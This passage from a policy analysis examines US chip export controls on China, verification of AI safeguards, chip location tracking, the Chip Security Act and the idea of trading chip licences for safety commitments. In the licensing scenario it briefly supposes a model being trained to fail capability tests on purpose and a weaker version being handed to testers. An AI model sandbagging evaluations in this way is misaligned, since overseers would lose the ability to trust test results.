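*America First Meets Safety First*, by Brundage and Werner (2025), accepts that controls slowed China but argues that they only delay its getting very powerful AI. If Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, rush to build enormous data centres, or even go to war. The essay recommends reassuring Beijing that the United States doesn't intend to use AI to undermine its authority, while continuing to compete.

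Triolo thinks the most dangerous moment could come when one country believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. The first might then attack the other's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bauschard makes the same objection to Amodei's plan, writing that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

Amodei fears an even race, while his critics worry about one side pulling away. History doesn't settle this disagreement, because no country has yet been in either position with technology this powerful. Four years of chip controls have not led to an attack on a data centre or on Taiwan. That is only mildly reassuring because, according to Chan, Chinese officials seem to think rapid AI self-improvement is still far away. They would have more reason to act if they began to believe American companies' forecasts.

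On a smaller scale, controls have already caused retaliation. China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in missiles, drones and electric motors, and the United States became more careful. Feith says that after Beijing threatened to respond, the administration shelved a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Chan as saying that Washington has to proceed carefully, partly because American data centres rely on Chinese components. Washington may therefore trade away a control during a dispute over minerals, which makes controls an unreliable basis for a long-term safety plan.

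### Have controls damaged the safety talks?

Triolo argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked an international system for AI safety and would continue to do so. Blacklists had made it harder for Chinese organisations to attend conferences, and Chinese companies were missing from the industry groups where American developers discuss their safety policies. He cited Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

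The 2026 talks went better than one would expect from Triolo's argument. The two countries agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel while strict chip controls were in force, so controls evidently don't prevent the governments from talking.

Chip export controls may still limit what the two governments can agree on. Neither country has accepted a duty to test models or restrict releases, and a Chinese official who suspects that safety is an excuse for containment will be reluctant to offer one. But Trump also opposes international regulation, so the controls can't be the only reason for the lack of progress. McGuire's view that controls and safety talks can proceed separately has held up for modest agreements, but it hasn't been tested on one that would require Chinese companies to change what they release.

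### China's position

China's government regards the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Its Commerce Ministry responded to Amodei's September essay as if a businessman's proposals were American policy. It said they were "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

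Chinese experts quoted in state media made more specific criticisms. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei is asking for restrictions to slow China down even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

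Xiang's criticism identifies a real tension in Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips and tries to make its own lead as large as possible. That gives Beijing little reason to trust the offer. China can also point out that the Commerce Department justified the original controls by citing China's military and surveillance, and didn't mention criminals misusing a public model. Xiao's point about Anthropic's interests is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument for controls is wrong. Feith and McGuire, who don't sell AI models, reach similar conclusions.

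China's preferred alternative is open development and cooperation between countries. Xi also wants China to depend less on foreign technology. Chhabra quotes him telling the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key core technologies. These aims are compatible, because open models spread Chinese technology and reduce China's reliance on systems that Washington can cut off. But open models leave the misuse problem unsolved. In the replies to Amodei that Stan reports, the experts don't explain how anyone would stop a criminal from using a dangerous model after its developer has published the weights.

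### How well the evidence supports each argument

| Argument | Empirical claim it rests on | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A longer lead gives defenders time | Defenders get a restricted American model first and repair flaws before attackers have an equal one | Good for cyberattacks, after the work with Mythos; single chip decisions add only weeks or a few months |
| A longer lead lets American developers slow down | Companies or the government will spend the lead on safety | Weak; Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, but no law binds its rivals and Trump opposes a slowdown |
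| A Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself | Chinese developers take less care than American ones | Good for safeguards against misuse; unclear for loss of control |
| Selling older chips keeps China dependent | Beijing will let companies buy American chips and support its own chipmakers less | Weak; Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland |
| Controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | China makes more chips, sooner, than it would have without controls | Some evidence of greater effort; output is still very small |
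| Scarcity encourages open-weight release | Companies with more chips would keep their weights private | Plausible but unproven; China promoted open source before the chip controls |
| Scarcity reduces safety testing | Computing power is what limits testing | Weak; tests are cheap compared with training |
| Containment makes Beijing take more risks | Chinese leaders see American AI as an urgent threat | Mostly conjecture so far, apart from trade retaliation |
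| Controls spoil safety talks | The governments would agree to more without them | Mixed; talks advanced in 2026 despite the controls but produced no duties for developers |

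## Checking compliance, and tying chip access to safeguards

Neither government is likely to keep burdensome safeguard rules if it believes the other has stopped enforcing its own. To be confident that China was enforcing its rules, American officials would need to know that Chinese developers had tested their models for dangerous capabilities, that they had changed what they released when the results were bad, and that nobody had trained a large model in secret. Chinese officials would need to know the same about American developers.

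| What a government wants to know | What it can see from outside | What it can see only with access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the model? | Results that the developer publishes | Test logs, and which version the testers used |
| Did the developer act on the results? | Whether it published the weights, and how the released model behaves | Models it shelved or uses only internally |
| Did anyone train a large undeclared model? | Very large data centres, from their heat and electricity use | What the chips were computing |

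The release of a dangerous model's weights is the easiest thing to check and matters most for misuse. If China banned such releases, anyone could prove a breach by downloading the model and testing it, but by then the model could not be recalled. Compliance would also be harder to observe if Chinese developers kept their models closed, because foreign testers would see only what the developers' filters let through.

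### Test results and inspections

Published test results are weak evidence unless others can repeat the tests, and Chinese companies rarely publish any results. Independent tests of released models, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3, are more reliable. But they can't show whether a developer skipped its own tests or ignored the results, and either would be a failure of enforcement.

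A government may distrust tests its rival has run. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI version, testing offices in both countries could examine the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and compare their findings. Neither side would have to reveal a closed model. If the findings agreed, a later accusation from either side would be more credible.

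Evaluators inside a company can see shelved models, internal use and the tests run before a release. But if they report only to the US government, Chinese officials learn nothing from them. The audit summaries that Illinois will require companies to publish from 2028 would give those officials a little information. A stricter audit would include short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing, reports that the researchers who proposed this stricter standard don't consider it feasible yet.

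### Finding a secret training run

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Small clusters are much harder to spot. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Electricity use also doesn't show whether a cluster is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise false alarms.

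Cloud companies' records are more informative, because they show which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips exchanged data. In one set of tests, software using such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If it were equally accurate on training and other work, and 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, it would correctly flag 19 of them but also wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors would therefore still need to investigate the flagged jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

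A customer can also split a training run among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Detecting this would require providers to share records, and those records would still not cover chips that a developer owns. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, though Kimi K3 is far larger, at 2.8 trillion.

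These methods would be more useful for enforcing a limit on very large training runs than for preventing misuse. Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with less than a twentieth of the compute set as California's threshold. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

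1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip and records which key belongs to which chip.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
5. The delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Several servers together narrow down the area.
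6. An official compares the area with the approved site and investigates if they don't match or the chip doesn't answer.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

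CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports critics' concern that operators could fool such checks with proxies or artificial delays. However, a delay only makes a chip look farther from the server. It can confuse the result or raise a false alarm, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. To do that, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device in Singapore that answers for the chip. Ansari thinks that a state's laboratories could physically attack individual chips this way, but that doing so to thousands would be implausibly expensive.

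Other limitations are harder to avoid. Some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong presumably couldn't reply either. The method is also too coarse for short distances. Shenzhen is about 30 kilometres from central Hong Kong, which adds about 0.3 milliseconds to a reply, and ordinary network delays can hide that. Most importantly, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. CSIS notes that the user of a chip in Singapore could be an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

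Cost is a minor obstacle. CSIS estimated that the software would cost less than $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure equals the price of 500 chips at $25,000 each.

NVIDIA has begun to require a version of these checks. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company told "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA plans physical inspections after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas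 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

The software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Blackwell and Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H200 is a Hopper chip, so the software can't confirm its identity this way.

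### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the act cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

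The text that the bill's sponsor offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to issue the final one. If the bill became law at the end of December with those deadlines, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027.

The June text would let exporters replace the signal-based check with regular on-site audits, or with statements from a reliable American company that it still controls all the chips. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm. It could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other export powers had not solved the problem.

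These options answer some objections to the original bill. That version required location checks within 180 days, but CSIS pointed out that major chip redesigns take two to three years. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes, and audits would work for data centres that are off the internet. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely or "geofencing" that stops it from working outside an approved area. This is weaker than a ban on requiring these features, but it makes clear that the act's main purpose is to detect smuggling.

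The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from an American non-profit, argues that tracking chips would let the United States export more of them, because officials could approve sales with less risk of smuggling. This is plausible for sales to Malaysia, where the main worry is that the chips will end up in China, but less relevant to licensed sales within China, where the worry is how the buyer will use them.

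The sponsors want to keep chips away from China's military, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) makes clear. The bill's June text does not address safeguards on models trained with the chips. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, including any that Chinese companies rent there.

### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published research, so secret work may be further along.

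| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable now | Miss chips that developers own |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable now, for rough detection | Can't identify AI training by itself |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Needs many staff and can't be continuous |
| Checks on cloud customers' identity | Near-term | Customers can spread work among providers |
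| Location checks in software | Near-term | Don't show who uses the chip |
| Counters in chips that measure computing | Needs research | No working prototype secure enough to rely on |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Not yet practical for the largest models |
| Remote disablement | Needs research; politically speculative | Gives one country power over another's computers |
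| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

NVIDIA's new requirement suggests that software location checks are now closer to routine use than the April rating implies. But the mechanisms that would reveal the most about training are the least ready. Chips like the H100 already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread until the early 2030s, and they would not help with chips that Chinese companies already own.

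For a proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat a few stretches of the training and check that they produce the same weights. This could show how the developer trained a declared model, but inspectors would also need to account for all the developer's chips to show that it had trained no others.

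Ansari recommends holding both mechanisms to the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which cheating should leave evidence that someone can find later, so neither mechanism would need to be impossible to defeat.

### Three ways to use chips as leverage

The United States could offer China more chips if the Chinese government required its developers to apply safeguards. It could instead license sales to individual companies on condition that they apply safeguards. Or it could keep the chips in data centres abroad and let Chinese companies rent them as long as they complied.

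| | Who would be bound | What would be required | What Washington could do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 licences now | The exporter and the buyer | Physical security, customer screening and no military use | Refuse more licences or blacklist the buyer |
| Deal between governments | Every developer in China | Tests and release rules under Chinese law | Stop further sales to the whole country |
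| Licence with safeguards | The buyer | Tests and release rules for the buyer's models | Refuse more licences or blacklist the buyer |
| Rental with safeguards | The company renting the chips | Tests and release rules for that company's models | Have the data centre cut off access |

The H200 licences already let officials question a buyer and attach conditions. But customer screening identifies who is using the chips and does not assess what a model can do. The condition closest to a safeguard limits a cloud company's transfers of model weights. To make it a safeguard obligation, Commerce would have to apply it to every buyer and state clearly that it covers open release.

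A deal between governments is the only one of these designs that addresses substitution. Under the others, attackers will switch to a company that bought no American chips. But a government deal is also the hardest to enforce proportionately, because if one small developer broke the rules, Washington would have to choose between punishing every Chinese company and ignoring the breach.

Renting out chips preserves the most leverage, because a data centre can cut off a customer on the day of a breach, but nobody can take back chips that are already in China. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals, so Commerce could try to add safeguard conditions to those licences, though its legal authority over rentals is already in doubt.

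### The case against linking them

The experts who have written most directly about the link oppose trading chips for safety, though they disagree about much else. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, so progress requires a lasting desire to solve it. A government that wanted only the chips would do the minimum. For example, it might require the agreed tests but ignore it when developers learned to pass them without making their models safer.

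MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-weight models. They would leave export controls to separate talks. Bargaining could stop the technical experts from speaking freely, since the other side might demand more in a deal if they admitted a weakness.

McGuire favours much tighter chip controls than MacCarthy and Schonander do, but they quote him as also wanting talks "narrowly focused on AI safety issues" that leave out export controls.

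Trading chips for safeguards could also give a government a reason to delay rules that it would otherwise have adopted for its own protection, so that it has something to offer in exchange.

The United States may not have much to offer, either. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, so offering more would be a weak incentive. Chinese developers want Blackwells, but the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is due to be added to the same defence bill, would block sales of that class of chip for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the act, as introduced in the House, would also give Congress 30 days to block certain other licences. Under the act, a president could promise chips and then be unable to deliver them.

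China may also refuse chips that the United States can track. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over claims that the H20 could reveal its location or allow someone to disable it remotely. NVIDIA denied that the chip had a "backdoor", CSIS reports.

### The case for linking them

The best argument for exchanging chip access for safeguards is that American leverage won't last. Brundage and Werner, who think chip controls only delay China, propose an AI deal whose commitments each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Their view of the controls supports using chip access as leverage while China still needs it, though they don't suggest exchanging chips for safeguards.

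Sheehan's objection is also weaker when the promise is simple and compliance is easy to see. A reluctant developer may do safety research badly, but outsiders can tell whether it has published a model's weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer would finish a dangerous model in month 9 and publish it at once. With extra American chips it would finish in month 6, but under the deal it would keep the weights private for a year, until month 18. If it keeps its promise, the deal gains nine months. If it takes the chips and publishes anyway, the deal loses three. With a probability *p* that it complies, the deal delays the unsafe model on average if

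18*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 9

This holds if *p* is more than 25%. But if another Chinese developer without American chips would publish an equally dangerous model in month 10, the first developer's restraint delays the danger only until then, so the 18 becomes 10 and *p* must be more than 75%. A deal with one company is therefore much harder to justify than a rule that binds all Chinese developers.

### One licence, from application to breach

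Suppose a Chinese developer with computing power equal to 100,000 H200s applies to buy 50,000 more. In return, it promises to test every new model with its refusals removed and not to publish the weights of any model that reaches an agreed level of skill at building exploits.

The licence has to define what level of capability is dangerous, and the two countries have no common threshold. If Commerce published the test questions, the developer could train its model to fail them on purpose, but if Commerce kept them secret, the developer couldn't tell in advance whether it was complying. An independent laboratory could hold the questions and run the test, but Beijing would have to let it examine an unreleased model, and would also have to approve the chip imports.

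Existing controls work best at the delivery stage. A laboratory checks that the chips match the licence, and audits or location checks can show that they reached the approved building and stayed there.

The developer also has Huawei chips and rents others abroad. If the licence covers only models trained on the 50,000 H200s, the developer can use the H200s to serve customers and train its most dangerous model on the other chips. Inspectors couldn't easily disprove its account of which chips trained which model, because no secure counter records what each chip did. The licence therefore has to cover all the company's models, whichever chips it used to train them.

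If a developer reports that its new model is below the dangerous level, an outside tester can check this only with access to the model. The developer could supply a weaker version, and inspectors might not discover the substitution until the developer released the real one.

The developer publishes a model's weights. Outside testers download the model and find within a week that it exceeds the agreed level. The breach is easy to prove, but copies are already on thousands of machines.

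As a penalty, Commerce can refuse new licences and blacklist the company, but the 50,000 chips it already has would keep working. By the earlier estimates, those chips have sped up the company's development by one and a half to three months. The threat of losing future chips would deter a company that expected to need many more, unless it could get them from smugglers or Huawei.

Washington could limit its losses by sending the chips in five batches of 10,000 and testing the company's models before each shipment. A company that broke its promise after the first batch would have gained only about two weeks and lost the other 40,000 chips. Renting the chips out would be safer, since the data centre could cut the company off as soon as testers confirmed the breach. But the company would still keep the model it had trained, and so would everyone who had downloaded it. The licence could prevent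 that only if an outside tester examined the model before release, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation.
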